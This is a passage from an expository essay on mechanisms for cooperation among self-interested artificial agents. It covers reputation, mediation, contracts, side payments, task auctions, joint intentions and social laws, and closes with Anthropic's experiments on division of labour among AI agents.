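Two programs that trade once may never meet again. A public record can replace repeated meetings because it lets any later partner punish a defector, even one the defector never wronged. If every new partner sees the defection and defects in response, the defector still loses 1 in each later round. The condition is again δ ≥ 1/2, where δ is now the chance that the agent will play another round with anybody.

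Baumann notes that this works only if reputations are accurate and widely known. Suppose each later partner learns of a defection with probability $q$. An agent that always defects gets 3 from partners who haven't heard and 1 from those who have, an average of 3 − 2$q$. With δ = 0.8, cooperating earns at least as much as always defecting only if $q$ is at least 0.625. If $q$ is one half or less, always defecting earns more whatever the value of δ.

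Even accurate records can fail if they show only who cooperated and who defected. An agent that meets a known defector should punish it by defecting, but this puts a defection on its own record, and later partners can't tell that it was justified. If it cooperates instead, it gets 0 rather than 1 in this round but keeps a clean record, which is worth 1 in each later round. So whenever δ is high enough to deter defection, it is also high enough to deter punishment. An agent that leaves the punishing to others is a second-order free-rider, because it benefits from the threat of punishment without giving up anything to maintain it. If every agent does this, defectors get 3 every time and the threat no longer deters them.

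The solution is to record the circumstances as well. Under a norm called standing, an agent loses its good reputation only if it defects on a partner who has one. An agent that punishes a known defector therefore keeps its good reputation, and it earns 1 instead of 0 because the defector will defect anyway. But to apply this norm, an agent needs to know its partner's past partners, their past partners, and so on. Tewolde and colleagues prove that cooperation can be a subgame perfect equilibrium with such full records. With simpler records, they show only that it can be a Nash equilibrium, which may depend on threats that nobody would want to carry out. They also point out that everyone else must correctly judge a dispute between two agents.

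### Mediation

A mediator is a third party that agents can delegate their decision to. Suppose it announces that it will cooperate for both agents if both delegate, and defect for an agent that delegates alone. The table shows an agent's payoff from each option.

| | Partner delegates | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Delegate | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Cooperate | 0 | 2 | 0 |
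| Defect | 1 | 3 | 1 |

Delegating is never worse than defecting, and it is better if the partner delegates. An agent that delegates can't end up as the lone cooperator, because the mediator never cooperates on behalf of just one agent. Navigation systems could act as mediators by routing all their users as a group.

In the three-player public goods game, the mediator would contribute only if all three agents delegated. Each would then get 1.5, and an agent that stayed out would reduce everyone's payoff, including its own, to 1. If the mediator contributed even when only two agents delegated, the third could stay out and get 2. The all-or-nothing rule gives every agent a reason to join, but it also lets a single agent prevent cooperation by refusing to delegate or malfunctioning.

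### Contracts

The contract described earlier made a defector pay a cooperator 2 points, but a smaller payment also works. If the payment is $t$, an agent facing a cooperator gets 2 by cooperating and 3 − $t$ by defecting. Against a defector, it gets $t$ by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Cooperating is better in both cases if $t$ is greater than 1. *Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) uses a payment of 1.5 in the same game, with 3 subtracted from every payoff. The agents have good reason to sign, since each gets 2 with the contract and 1 without it.

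Once a contract is in force, an agent should cooperate even if it thinks its partner will defect, whereas delegating to a mediator gains nothing against a defector. Contracts can also reach outcomes that the other mechanisms can't. If a lone defector gets 5 instead of 3, the highest total comes from one agent defecting while the other cooperates. An agent would normally refuse to be the lone cooperator, but a contract can make the defector pay it 2. The defector then gets 3 and the cooperator gets 2, which is at least as good for both as mutual cooperation.

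### A theorem for all four mechanisms

Suppose a game has a Nash equilibrium $s^*$, such as mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma, and a combination of actions $a$ that every agent strictly prefers to it, such as mutual cooperation. Tewolde and colleagues prove that mediation and contracts can each make the payoffs of $a$ achievable in a subgame perfect equilibrium. They prove the same for repetition, and for reputation with full records, if the chance of another round is high enough.

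The proof uses the same idea as grim trigger. Everyone plays $a$ unless somebody departs from the plan, and then everyone plays $s^*$. With repetition, a departure brings one gain but a loss in every later round, so the total loss is greater if δ is close enough to 1. Reputation works the same way, with each agent's standing determining whether the others punish it. For mediation and contracts, the agents first propose mediators or contracts and vote on them. Each agent proposes the one that supports $a$, approves only that one, and plays $s^*$ if that one isn't chosen. Under the contract in the proof, each agent pays $M$ to every other agent that does its part, where $M$ is more than any agent could gain by changing its action. The payments cancel if everyone complies.

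The theorem shows that cooperation can be an equilibrium under these rules, but universal defection remains one. An agent whose partner will always defect does best to defect in every round. No agent gains by being the only one to delegate, or by accepting a contract that the other agent rejects.

How easily agents can escape the bad equilibrium depends on the mechanism. Suppose δ is 0.8 and each agent either uses grim trigger or always defects. The table gives an agent's expected total over the whole game.

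| | Partner uses grim trigger | Partner always defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grim trigger | 10 | 4 |
| Always defect | 7 | 5 |

Repetition has turned the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. Starting with cooperation is worthwhile only if the agent thinks its partner is at least 25% likely to do the same. Delegating to a mediator or signing a contract avoids this gamble because an agent whose partner refuses gets 1, the same as if both had refused. This is a reason to expect mediation and contracts to work better than repetition, and they were also the most effective in Tewolde and colleagues' tests with language models.

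### Contracts among learning agents

Christoffersen and colleagues go further and eliminate the bad equilibria. In their version, one agent proposes a contract, any other agent can veto it, and then the game begins. They prove that if the proposer can choose from a wide enough range of contracts, every subgame perfect equilibrium yields the highest possible total reward.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the partner can get 1 by refusing, so it will never accept less. The proposer keeps the rest of the total, so it has a selfish reason to make the total as large as possible. It offers a contract that punishes defection and charges the partner 1 for signing. Both then cooperate, and the proposer gets 3 while its partner gets 1. The partner is indifferent between accepting and refusing, but in any equilibrium it accepts. If it refused an offer of exactly 1, the proposer would want to offer slightly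 more, and it could always improve on that offer by moving closer to 1, so it would have no best offer.

The participation condition therefore holds, but only just, and the proposer takes the whole gain. Christoffersen and colleagues say that this doesn't matter for a fleet of robots with one purpose but is clearly unfair elsewhere. Limiting the size of payments would help the other agents but might reduce the total gain. Letting several agents make proposals isn't an easy solution either, because the equilibria may then be inefficient.

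Contracts were also tested on programs that learn by trial and error. In a game called Cleanup, agents earn rewards by eating apples, which grow only if somebody removes waste from a river. Cleaning earns nothing, so selfish agents don't clean. Under the contract, the other agents paid an agent for each piece of waste it removed. In another game, cars had no reason to let an ambulance through until a contract allowed the ambulance to pay them for it.

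Christoffersen and colleagues tested these games and three others with groups of two, four and eight agents. Contracts led to full cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma for all three group sizes. Agents without contracts did much worse, even when they could reward each other, because rewards given without a prior commitment don't change the equilibria.

Standard training was less successful in Cleanup with four or eight agents, probably because the agents had to learn how to act under contracts and which ones to propose at the same time. Christoffersen and colleagues therefore had the agents practise under randomly chosen contracts first, then taught them to propose and accept contracts. In the three more complex games, this method did at least as well as a single program controlling all the agents, except in one two-agent game with enough apples for both. The evidence is limited because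 the payments were built into the agents' rewards, so no agent could break a contract.

### Promises without consent

Contracts that need everyone's agreement avoid a problem shown in *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms* (Jackson and Wilkie, 2002). In its model, each player can promise payments to the others before the game, without anyone's approval. The outcome is not always efficient, even though the promises are binding and cost nothing to make, and everyone knows the payoffs.

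*Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments* (Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) explains why this is surprising. If each agent in the prisoner's dilemma promises to pay the other 1 for cooperating, mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium. But an agent can also use promises to commit itself to defecting. Suppose a lone defector gets 3.5 instead of 3. One agent promises to pay its partner 5 if it cooperates, which makes defecting its own dominant choice. It also promises to pay its partner slightly more than 1 if the partner cooperates while it defects. The partner's best response is to cooperate, and the first agent gets almost 2.5, more than the 2 it would get from mutual cooperation. Since both agents can do this, promises that support mutual cooperation won't last.

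Tewolde and colleagues cite Jackson and Wilkie as showing that unilateral promises will not achieve cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. That claim is too broad, because the result depends on the payoffs. If a lone defector gets only 3, the scheme yields slightly less than 2 and isn't worth using.

Geffner and colleagues propose that agents make their promises in small, capped steps and continue only if everyone consents. In their example, two agents get 0 each at the existing equilibrium, while another outcome would give the first agent 10 and the second −3. The first agent promises the second 1 unit at a time, and after six steps that outcome is worth 4 to the first and 3 to the second. If either agent tries something else, the other stops the process and they return to 0 each. The cap keeps any single promise from removing that fallback. Geffner and colleagues prove that this works in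 almost any finite game, for any outcome that has the highest total payoff and leaves everyone better off than an existing equilibrium. They suggest a default, such as an equal split, because the agents may still disagree about how to divide the gains.

### Outside payments, taxes and subsidies

*K-Implementation* (Monderer and Tennenholtz, 2004) considers an outsider who wants the agents to cooperate and can credibly promise them payments, but can't fine them or forbid any action. The paper defines $k$ as the amount the outsider must actually pay to make the desired actions the only undominated ones.

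In their example, two agents each choose between a fast service, worth 6, and a slow one, worth 4. If both choose the same service, each gets half its value. The outsider promises to pay the first agent 10 if both choose the fast service, and the second agent 10 if both choose the slow one. The fast service is now dominant for the first agent and the slow one for the second, so they choose different services and the outsider pays nothing.

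The price of an outcome $z$ is the sum of what each agent could gain by deviating from it alone:

$$k(z) = \sum_i \max_{x_i}\,[u_i(x_i, z_{-i}) - u_i(z)].$$

This is zero exactly when $z$ is already a Nash equilibrium. In the stag hunt, the outsider can promise 2 to anyone who hunts alone. This makes hunting dominant, so both agents hunt and the outsider never has to pay. In the prisoner's dilemma, each agent would gain 1 by defecting on a cooperator, so the outsider has to pay a total of 2 every time both cooperate, which is as much as mutual cooperation adds to the agents' total payoff. A reliable outsider can therefore solve a coordination problem for free but has to pay to solve a social dilemma.

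An authority that can tax agents can make cooperation dominant at lower cost by taxing defection at more than 1. Nobody then defects, so nobody pays the tax. The difficulty is getting the agents to accept the authority.

*Designing Equilibria in Concurrent Games with Social Welfare and Temporal Logic Constraints* (Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues, 2024) studies how an outsider with a limited budget can use rewards to steer agents over a long series of moves. In one example, two robots travel back and forth between opposite corners of a small grid. Each has two equally short routes, and if both go through the same middle square, they may collide. Sharing that square and avoiding each other are both equilibria. Rewarding each robot for using its own middle square removes the equilibria in which they share one. The first robot's average payoff per move rises from 0.5 to 1 on the rewarded route,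 so it has no reason to take any other.

Gutierrez and colleagues distinguish between making *some* equilibrium satisfy the designer's requirement and making *every* equilibrium satisfy it. A designer needs the second to rule out universal defection. It is generally harder to compute, at least for the simpler of the two formal languages they use to write requirements.

The designer can also let a program learn the right incentives. Baumann trained a planning agent to reward and punish other agents by predicting how they would change their behaviour in response. The other agents learned to cooperate in games where they otherwise learned to defect. In some games, they kept cooperating after he switched the planning agent off. In other games, it had to keep intervening, though less over time. Theory would predict this difference, since mutual cooperation is already an equilibrium in some games,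 such as the stag hunt, but not in others, such as the prisoner's dilemma.

### Self-enforcing protocols

A protocol is self-enforcing if agents do best by following it even when no one makes them. *Co-Utility* (Domingo-Ferrer, Soria-Comas and Ciobotaru, 2015) defines such a protocol as one that always leads to an equilibrium and gives each participant more than it would get by staying out.

Internet congestion control is their example of a protocol that fails this test. A computer that follows the rules sends data faster and faster until it detects congestion, then slows down sharply. In their simplified version, two honest users get 2 units of bandwidth each. A cheat who always sends at full speed gets 3 and leaves an honest user with 1, and two cheats get 1 each. So cheating gets a user more bandwidth if the other user is honest, and no less if the other user cheats.

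Some protocols choose an equilibrium based on the preferences that agents report, which gives the agents a reason to lie. Suppose a wife prefers the opera, her husband prefers football, and both would rather go out together than separately. If the protocol picks the wife's favourite equilibrium, the husband can pretend that he wouldn't go to the opera even with her, which leaves going to football together as the only equilibrium. Auctions can make honesty the best policy, but they do so through payments.

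Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues prefer "co-utile" protocols, in which agents don't have to report their preferences and the best way to help oneself is to help the other agent. They apply the idea to hiding what people search for online. If submitting a stranger's query makes a user's own search history less revealing, the user has a selfish reason to do it. Such protocols need no courts or payments, but they only work if the agents' interests already fit together in this way, which they don't in a one-off prisoner's dilemma.

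### What the rules depend on

Repetition and reputation need no enforcer, because the agents carry out the punishments themselves. Mediation and contracts need someone to hold the mediator to its announced plan or collect the payments. An agent with no money can sign a contract and defect anyway, and a mediator may not follow its plan if its operator has a stake in the outcome.

Enforcement also requires knowing who did what. Suppose an inspector catches a defector with probability $q$ and wrongly accuses a cooperator with probability $e$, and anyone it accuses pays the other agent $t$. Cooperation is then dominant if

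$$(q - e)\,t > 1.$$

With perfect inspection, any payment above 1 is enough to deter defection. If the inspector catches 60% of defectors and wrongly accuses 20% of cooperators, the payment has to be above 2.5, and wrongly accused cooperators will have to pay it too. If defectors are no more likely to be accused than cooperators, no payment works. Christoffersen and colleagues show that a contract doesn't need a record of everyone's actions if the resulting state of the world reveals who deviated. If a river is dirty, for example, somebody failed to clean it, but its state may not reveal who.

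Payments also have to be worth something to the agent that receives them. Tewolde and colleagues give the example of an object with sentimental value, which is worth less to anyone else. A program whose only goal is to deliver food to one town might accept trucks as compensation, but it has no use for money it can't spend on deliveries. Repetition, reputation and mediation avoid this problem because they don't involve transfers.

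Finally, someone has to propose a good contract. Tewolde and colleagues consider this perhaps the critical task, and they leave it to the agents. In Christoffersen and colleagues' experiments, the researchers decided what the contracts could pay for, and the agents chose only the amount. The researchers could do this because they already knew that the group needed waste picked up. In a less familiar setting, a contract may reward the wrong thing. For example, an agent that earns money for each piece of waste it removes has no reason to stop the waste from reaching the river.

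## The third view: organise the work through shared sub-goals, roles and laws

Agents with good incentives still have to settle who does what. If two robots need the same corridor cleared, they may duplicate the work, or each may wait for the other to start. The third view is that cooperation depends on organising the work by finding sub-goals the agents share, giving each agent a role, and setting laws that limit what agents may do so that they don't interfere with each other.

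A sub-goal is a state an agent wants because it leads to the agent's desired state. One robot may want the corridor clear so it can deliver medicine, and the other so it can wash the floor. Each robot benefits when the other clears the corridor, even if it doesn't care about the other's purpose.

### Deals over joint plans

In the theory of Zlotkin and Rosenschein, two agents with different goals look for a joint plan that ends in a state both accept. An agent's utility from a deal is the cost of reaching its goal alone minus the expected cost of its role in the joint plan. A deal meets the participation condition if this utility is at least zero for both agents. The agents bargain only over Pareto-optimal deals that meet this condition.

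The plan with the least total work may have unequal roles. In one example, two agents can finish if one does 6 units of work and the other 3, or if each does 5. The first plan takes 9 units instead of 10, but neither agent wants the larger role. If each role takes the same amount of work whichever agent fills it, they can toss a coin for the roles, and each then expects to do 4.5 units.

Zlotkin and Rosenschein prove that when roles are interchangeable like this, an acceptable deal exists exactly when some joint plan meets two conditions. The total cost of the two roles must not exceed the agents' combined stand-alone costs, and the lower-cost role must not cost more than the lower of the two stand-alone costs. The second condition is necessary because a lottery can't bring an agent's expected cost below that of the lower-cost role. If both roles cost 3 and the agents' stand-alone costs are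 2 and 10, the plan saves 6 in total, but the first agent does better alone.

Sometimes one agent's presence raises the cost of the other's goal, as it did for the husband who had to drive his wife to work. To allow deals in such cases, Zlotkin and Rosenschein replace the stand-alone cost with the goal's worth, the highest cost the agent would accept to reach it. In their example, two agents rearrange some blocks, and the roles cost 2 and 6. The first agent's goal is worth 3 to it and the second's is worth 6, which leaves 1 unit of gain to share. They split it equally through a lottery that gives the first agent the role that costs 2 with a probability of 7/8. The first agent's expected cost is then 2.5 and the second's is 5.5.

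The agent that wants its goal more therefore does more of the work, which gives it a reason to understate its goal's worth. If the second agent claimed that its goal was worth only 5, its expected cost would fall from 5.5 to 5, which would double its gain. But if the first agent also understated its goal's worth by 1, the claims would add up to 7, less than the work's cost of 8, and the agents would miss a deal that could have helped them both.

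### Two robots and two jobs

Agents with different abilities can't simply swap roles. Suppose robots A and B both need the corridor cleared and a shelf mended. A would take 2 hours to clear the corridor and 3 to mend the shelf, while B would take 6 and 4. Alone, A would work for 5 hours and B for 10.

| Plan | Hours worked (A, B) | Hours saved (A, B) | Total hours | Product of savings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
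| A does both | 5, 0 | 0, 10 | 5 | 0 |
| A clears, B mends | 2, 4 | 3, 6 | 6 | 18 |
| B clears, A mends | 3, 6 | 2, 4 | 9 | 8 |
| B does both | 0, 10 | 5, 0 | 10 | 0 |

Total work is lowest if A does everything. This plan meets the participation condition, since A works for 5 hours either way, but B gets the whole gain. The condition ensures that no agent loses from the deal, but it doesn't determine how they split the gain.

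Zlotkin and Rosenschein prefer mechanisms that maximise the product of the agents' utilities, which here are the hours each robot saves. A plan that saves one robot no time has a product of zero, so this rule favours plans that help both. It picks the plan in which A clears and B mends.

The rule comes from the mathematician John Nash, who showed that, under certain assumptions about the possible deals, it is the only one that meets five criteria of fairness. The deal must meet the participation condition, be Pareto-optimal, and give agents in identical positions the same utility. The choice must not depend on the units in which each agent measures its utility, or on the presence of options that nobody would have chosen. The criterion about units is useful when agents have different designers, who may measure utility differently. If A reported its savings in minutes and B in hours, a rule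 that maximised the sum would favour A, but the change of units would not affect which plan had the highest product.

Whether the result is fair depends on whether one compares percentages or hours. Each robot saves 60% of the time it would have spent alone, but B saves twice as many hours. The robots could equalise the hours saved with a lottery in which B does both jobs with probability 3/8 and they split the work otherwise. Each would then expect to save 3.75 hours, but the expected total work would rise from 6 hours to 7.5.

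A is faster at both jobs, but B gives up less clearing by mending the shelf. In the time A takes to mend it, A could clear one and a half corridors. In the time B takes, B could clear only two-thirds of one. Economists call this a comparative advantage in mending. If B mends and A clears, the two jobs take 6 hours of work in total, compared with 9 if the robots swap. Working side by side, the robots finish after 4 hours, whereas A alone would need 5.

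Zlotkin and Rosenschein assume that agents can't pay each other. If they can, the plan with the least work becomes attractive again. Suppose the owners value an hour of either robot's time at $1. B's owner could pay A's owner $3.50 for A to do both jobs. A's owner would then be $3.50 better off than if the robots worked alone, and B's owner $6.50 better off, so both would do better than with the split.

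### Bidding for tasks

So far, everyone has known how long each robot takes. When only the robot's owner knows, the other agents have to rely on the owner's report. The contract net, a protocol for handing out tasks, relies on such reports. An agent that can't do a task becomes its manager and announces it to the others. Agents with the right skills send bids, and the manager awards the task to the most suitable bidder. The winner does the work, perhaps handing on parts of it in the same way, and sends back the result.

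The contract net alone doesn't give agents a reason to bid honestly. If the manager pays winners what they bid, and A can guess B's costs, A will ask for just under $6 to clear the corridor and just under $4 to mend the shelf.

In a second-price auction, the lowest bidder wins each task, but the manager pays it the second-lowest bid. If both robots bid their true costs, A wins both tasks and gets $6 and $4. Its bid affects only whether it wins, not what it earns. For the corridor, any bid below $6 earns A the same $6. A bid above $6 would lose it a job on which it makes $4. B could win the corridor only by bidding less than $2, and it would then get $2 for six hours' work. So neither robot can gain by lying, whatever the other bids. (This assumes that doing one job doesn't change the cost of the other. If B could mend the shelf more cheaply once it was in the corridor, its best bid for one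 job would depend on whether it expected to win the other.)

The auction minimises the total hours worked, but the designer may want the jobs finished as soon as possible. A takes 5 hours to do both jobs, but the robots could have finished in 4 by splitting them. The delay can be much worse in a larger group. Suppose ten robots each need about an hour for each of ten jobs, and one of them is slightly faster at everything. It wins all ten auctions and takes almost ten hours, while the others stand idle. In *Algorithmic Mechanism Design*, Nisan and Ronen study how to schedule tasks among selfish agents and propose mechanisms with verification, in which the designer checks how long the work took before paying. They give an optimal mechanism of this kind, but it can take exponentially long to compute. Checking the hours also doesn't reveal how carefully a robot worked.

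Someone has to fund the payments. An outside manager who buys both jobs pays $10 for work that costs A only $5, and the extra $5 is the price of getting honest bids. If there is no manager, the obvious payer is B's owner, who gets a clear corridor and a mended shelf without B doing anything. But B's bids would then determine how much its owner pays. If B bid honestly, its owner would pay $10 and gain nothing compared with B working alone. B could reduce the payment to $6.50 by bidding $3 and $3.50. But if B misjudged A's costs and bid too low, it would win a job that A could have done faster.

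This is an instance of a general limit that the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983. Suppose B has a job that would cost it between $0 and $10, and A could do it instead at a cost in the same range. All costs in that range are equally likely, the two costs are independent, and each agent knows only its own. If a rule always gives the job to the cheaper agent, makes honesty each agent's best policy and meets the participation condition, it loses money on average, so an outsider has to subsidise it. Without a subsidy, the best rule for these numbers moves the job to A only if A is at least $2.50 cheaper, and it captures about 84% of the possible savings.

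The theorem doesn't constrain a single owner, who needn't meet the participation condition. Separate owners can sometimes avoid its limits by signing up before they know their costs. Each then compares the average results of joining and staying out, and a rule that funds itself can achieve all the savings.

Agents may also lie about their tasks by hiding some or inventing others. Zlotkin and Rosenschein's *A Domain Theory for Task Oriented Negotiation* shows that whether lying benefits them depends on how the tasks' costs combine. In concave domains, an extra task adds less cost the more tasks an agent already has. No lie is beneficial there if the deals are all-or-nothing, meaning that a lottery decides which agent does everything. In the wider class of subadditive domains, where doing two sets of tasks together never costs more than doing them separately, an agent can often gain by inventing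 a decoy task.

### Joint intentions

A fair division of work can still fail if an agent drops its part without telling anyone. Wooldridge and Jennings, in *The Cooperative Problem-Solving Process*, therefore model cooperation from its beginning to the end of the work, in four stages:

1. An agent recognises that cooperation could help it. It believes that some group can achieve its goal, and either it can't do so alone or it would rather not.
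2. It asks others for help. If this succeeds, the group has a loose commitment to act together.
3. The group negotiates a joint plan.
4. The members carry out their roles, under rules about how to treat one another while they do so.

Agents in the model choose whether to join and aren't necessarily helpful by nature, and cooperation can break down at any stage.

Wooldridge and Jennings argue that one can't always recognise cooperation from behaviour alone. When it starts to rain in a park, everyone may run to the same tree. A dance troupe whose choreography ends at the tree may make exactly the same movements, but only the dancers have a shared goal. The difference matters when something goes wrong. If the tree falls over, a person who only wants to stay dry looks for other shelter, whereas a dancer also has to think about the rest of the troupe.

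Wooldridge and Jennings explain the dancers' cooperation using commitments and conventions. A commitment is a promise to bring about some state, and a convention specifies when an agent may abandon that promise and what it must do then. Under their basic convention, if an agent finds that the goal has been achieved, that it is impossible, or that the reason for pursuing it no longer holds, the agent must take on the new goal of making sure the whole group knows.

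Suppose B finds that the shelf is beyond repair. If it simply moves on to another job, A clears the corridor and then waits for a shelf that nobody is mending. Under the convention, B has to tell A first, and they can look for a new plan.

Strictly speaking, the convention requires mutual belief, which means that A and B both believe the shelf is beyond repair, each believes that the other believes it, and so on without end. Wooldridge and Jennings acknowledge that no system can achieve this if messages may get lost. B can't be sure that its message arrived until A confirms it, and A can't be sure that B received the confirmation. A real system has to stop exchanging confirmations at some point, usually after one acknowledgement.

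A joint commitment is stronger than the joint plans in Zlotkin and Rosenschein's theory, where each agent is committed only to its own goal and its own part. If one drops out, the other continues only if that is in its own interest. But Wooldridge and Jennings don't explain why a selfish agent would honour the stronger commitment. Telling A about the shelf takes B some time, and only A benefits. Wooldridge and Jennings present their model as a specification for cooperative systems, and object that game theory ignores the difficulty of computing what to do and relies on utilities that designers often can't supply. This is a fair complaint about game theory as a programming tool, but selfish agents still need incentives. If the robots have different owners, the duty to report needs something like a contract or a reputation to back it.

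### When goals overlap only in part

The first stage of the model, recognising a chance to cooperate, is difficult when agents don't know each other's goals. For example, two travellers should share a taxi only if they are going the same way. In *Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals*, Taylor-Davies, Bramley and Lucas (2026) trained agents to make this kind of judgement.

In one of their games, two agents move around a grid. An agent gets 1 for reaching a corner it wants, but only if the other agent goes there too. The centre is worth 0.2 and doesn't require a partner. Each agent sees a noisy cue to its partner's goals. If both want the same corner, they should meet there. Otherwise, the learning agent should settle for the centre. An agent can fail by cooperating too much, waiting in a corner for a partner that will never come, or by cooperating too little, taking the 0.2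 when it could have had 1.

An agent trained with a standard learning algorithm chose the correct tile less than 30% of the time when the goals didn't overlap. Taylor-Davies and colleagues did better with a method called GRILL, in which the agent first imitates recordings of other agents to learn how to pursue each goal, then learns by trial and error which goal to pursue with which partner. GRILL earned more reward than three other methods, particularly in a harder game where the agents collected fruit. There it pursued worthwhile goals, meaning ones it both wanted and could achieve with that partner or alone, more than 90% of the time. However, when the goals did overlap, it missed many chances to cooperate, slightly more than the other methods did.

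A second version of GRILL also learned to predict its partner's actions. This raised its score in the fruit game by only 5.5% when the cues to the partner's goals were clear, but by 142.6% when there were no cues. Agents that can announce their goals might not need such a model if they have no reason to lie. The experiments used only one partner at a time and a grid that was fully visible to the agents, so they don't show how well the method works in larger groups.

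Agents also have to coordinate when they have no goal in common. In an example from Grant, Kraus and Wooldridge's *Intentions in Equilibrium*, Bob plans to watch football at home, so his wife Alice, who dislikes football, arranges to visit friends. They have no joint plan, but Alice's plan depends on Bob's. The paper calls a set of intentions Nash-stable if it is a Nash equilibrium when each agent judges by its own beliefs.

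In another example, Alice and Bob each need one of two parking spaces. Parking is worth 100 to each of them, but the easy space takes 10 units of effort and the awkward one takes 25. If each ignores the other, both head for the easy space, and only one can have it. The two arrangements in which they take different spaces are both stable, but the payoffs don't determine who gets the easy one. A simple role, such as "Alice parks on the left", would settle it.

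Agents with stable intentions can also miss an easy improvement when they disagree about the facts. Suppose Alice runs an office and wants a holiday, but Bob, who would have to keep the office open, is ill. Bob can take an antibiotic at a cost of 20 or a homeopathic remedy at a cost of 10, and he believes that both work. Alice knows that the remedy doesn't. Bob takes the remedy, so Alice has to stay at work. If he had taken the antibiotic, Alice could have gone on holiday and gained 30 in utility, three times the extra cost to Bob. She could pay him the difference or convince him that the remedy doesn't work.

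There may be no stable set of intentions. If Alice wants to go to the pub only when Bob stays away, and Bob wants to go only when Alice goes, one of them always wants to change plans.

### Social laws

Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995), in *On social laws for artificial agent societies*, imagine a building with a hundred robots, each programmed by a different person. A single programmer can't plan all their movements, particularly if people keep adding and removing robots. But if the robots negotiate whenever their paths cross, they may do little else. Shoham and Tennenholtz propose that the programmers agree in advance on social laws that restrict what robots may do, such as a law that they keep to the right of the path. If every robot obeys that law, none will collide head-on, and each can plan its own route without knowing where the others are going.

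A law has to leave agents enough freedom to reach their goals, so it can't prevent collisions by forbidding all movement. Shoham and Tennenholtz compare two less extreme laws for robots on a square grid. The first sends all robots along one winding loop through every square. It works even if the robots can't sense each other, but a robot that needs to reach the square just behind it has to go almost all the way round, which takes nearly 10,000 steps on a 100 by 100 grid.

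The second law assumes that robots can detect their immediate neighbours. It lays a network of one-way streets over the grid, with neighbouring streets running in opposite directions. Robots cross junctions in the order in which they arrive, and follow fixed rules inside the blocks between the streets. Shoham and Tennenholtz prove that no robots collide. If there are few robots for the size of the grid, a trip across it takes at most about three times as long as it would for a robot alone. A trip to a distant destination uses hardly any more energy, because the robot can switch off its engine while it waits.

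They designed these laws by hand. Finding a suitable law automatically is NP-complete in general, so no known method is fast in every case. But a designer needs to solve the problem only once, whereas robots without a law have to resolve conflicts every day.

Shoham and Tennenholtz assume that everyone obeys. In *On stable social laws and qualitative equilibria*, Tennenholtz (1998) asks when selfish agents would do so. His agents are cautious and choose the action with the best worst-case payoff. A law is stable if no forbidden action guarantees an agent a higher payoff than the allowed actions do, assuming the other agent obeys. The allowed actions must also all guarantee the agent the same payoff, because otherwise it would ignore the worse ones.

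A law to keep right is stable in this sense, but a law against defecting in the prisoner's dilemma is not, because an agent gains by breaking it. Shoham and Tennenholtz also mention a law that robots must return shared tools to their places. This law will probably need enforcement, because a robot that doesn't return a tool saves a trip, while the others have to search for it. Social laws can therefore solve coordination problems without enforcement, but in a social dilemma they need penalties or some other mechanism from the second view.

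A law that allows several actions can be more stable than one that prescribes a single action. Tennenholtz illustrates this with two investors who each have four options, A, B, C and D. Suppose each gets the following payoff, depending on what the other does.

| | Partner chooses A | Partner chooses B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A or B | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 2 |
| D | 2 | 0 |

If the law requires both investors to choose A, either can switch to D and get 2, and if it requires both to choose B, either can switch to C. But if the law only forbids C and D, an investor doesn't know whether its partner will choose A or B. Breaking the law might then earn it nothing, so a cautious investor obeys.

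This stability depends on the agents' caution. If an agent that maximises expected utility thinks its partner is equally likely to choose A or B, it expects a payoff of 1 from C or D, the same as from obeying. If the payoff for successful cheating were 3 instead of 2, the agent would expect 1.5 from cheating and break the law, although the worst case would still be 0. Tennenholtz defends the assumption of caution with the example of contractors who have promised clients a certain result and can't risk falling short. The assumption is less convincing for agents that make many small investments and can afford to lose some of them.

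Some games have no stable law even for cautious agents. In Tennenholtz's example, one agent wants to match its partner's choice, while the partner wants to choose differently, much like Alice and Bob with the pub. Deciding whether a game has a stable law that guarantees a given payoff is NP-complete.

### Division of labour among AI agents

Recent experiments suggest that AI agents can divide some kinds of work without a designer assigning roles. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a test in which 45 agents searched 15 open-source software projects for security flaws. All ran on Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model and had the same instructions. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and all of them shared a forum. They reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent decided which flaws were real and new.

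The group found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, the units of text that a model processes. Agents that worked independently on assigned parts of the code found 21 flaws using 6.5 million tokens. That is about 10 flaws per million tokens for the group and 3 for the independent agents. But Anthropic had confined the independent agents to core directories, and about half of the flaws the group found were outside them. Inside those directories, the two approaches used a comparable number of tokens per flaw.

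The experiment therefore doesn't show that talking to each other made the agents better at searching a given piece of code. Much of the group's advantage may have come from its freedom to choose where to look. The two methods were also largely complementary, with only 12 flaws found by both. The group missed 9 of the 21 flaws that the independent agents found, despite using four times as many tokens.

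The agents in the group built tools and specialised in different kinds of flaw. Unlike robots A and B, they all started with the same abilities, so none had a comparative advantage at first. An agent could gain one by building a tool for finding one kind of flaw, which would make other flaws of that kind easier to find. Anthropic expects such specialisation to outperform uncoordinated searching in future.

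Searching for flaws is easy to divide because agents don't depend on one another's results. Anthropic therefore also gave groups of 10 to 80 agents 12 hours to build a fantasy browser game, which required them to combine their work. Some groups received only a general instruction to form teams and cooperate. For others, the instructions either listed the teams to form, such as programmers, artists and play testers, or appointed one agent as chief executive to assign work to the others.

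The roles and the hierarchy made little difference. None of the games ran at human speed, and all had confusing interfaces and were hard to learn. The choice of model had a much larger effect on how the agents worked together. Anthropic measured this partly by counting pull requests, which are proposals to add code to the shared program. In groups of 80, agents running on the older models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 opened 876 and 980 pull requests respectively, but most were never added to the game. Their changes often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them.

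Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview got most of their changes accepted, but mainly because each agent kept to its own files. In effect, these agents followed a social law that prevents collisions by keeping everyone apart, so they hardly worked together. Only Sonnet 5 worked on shared files and still got most of its changes accepted.

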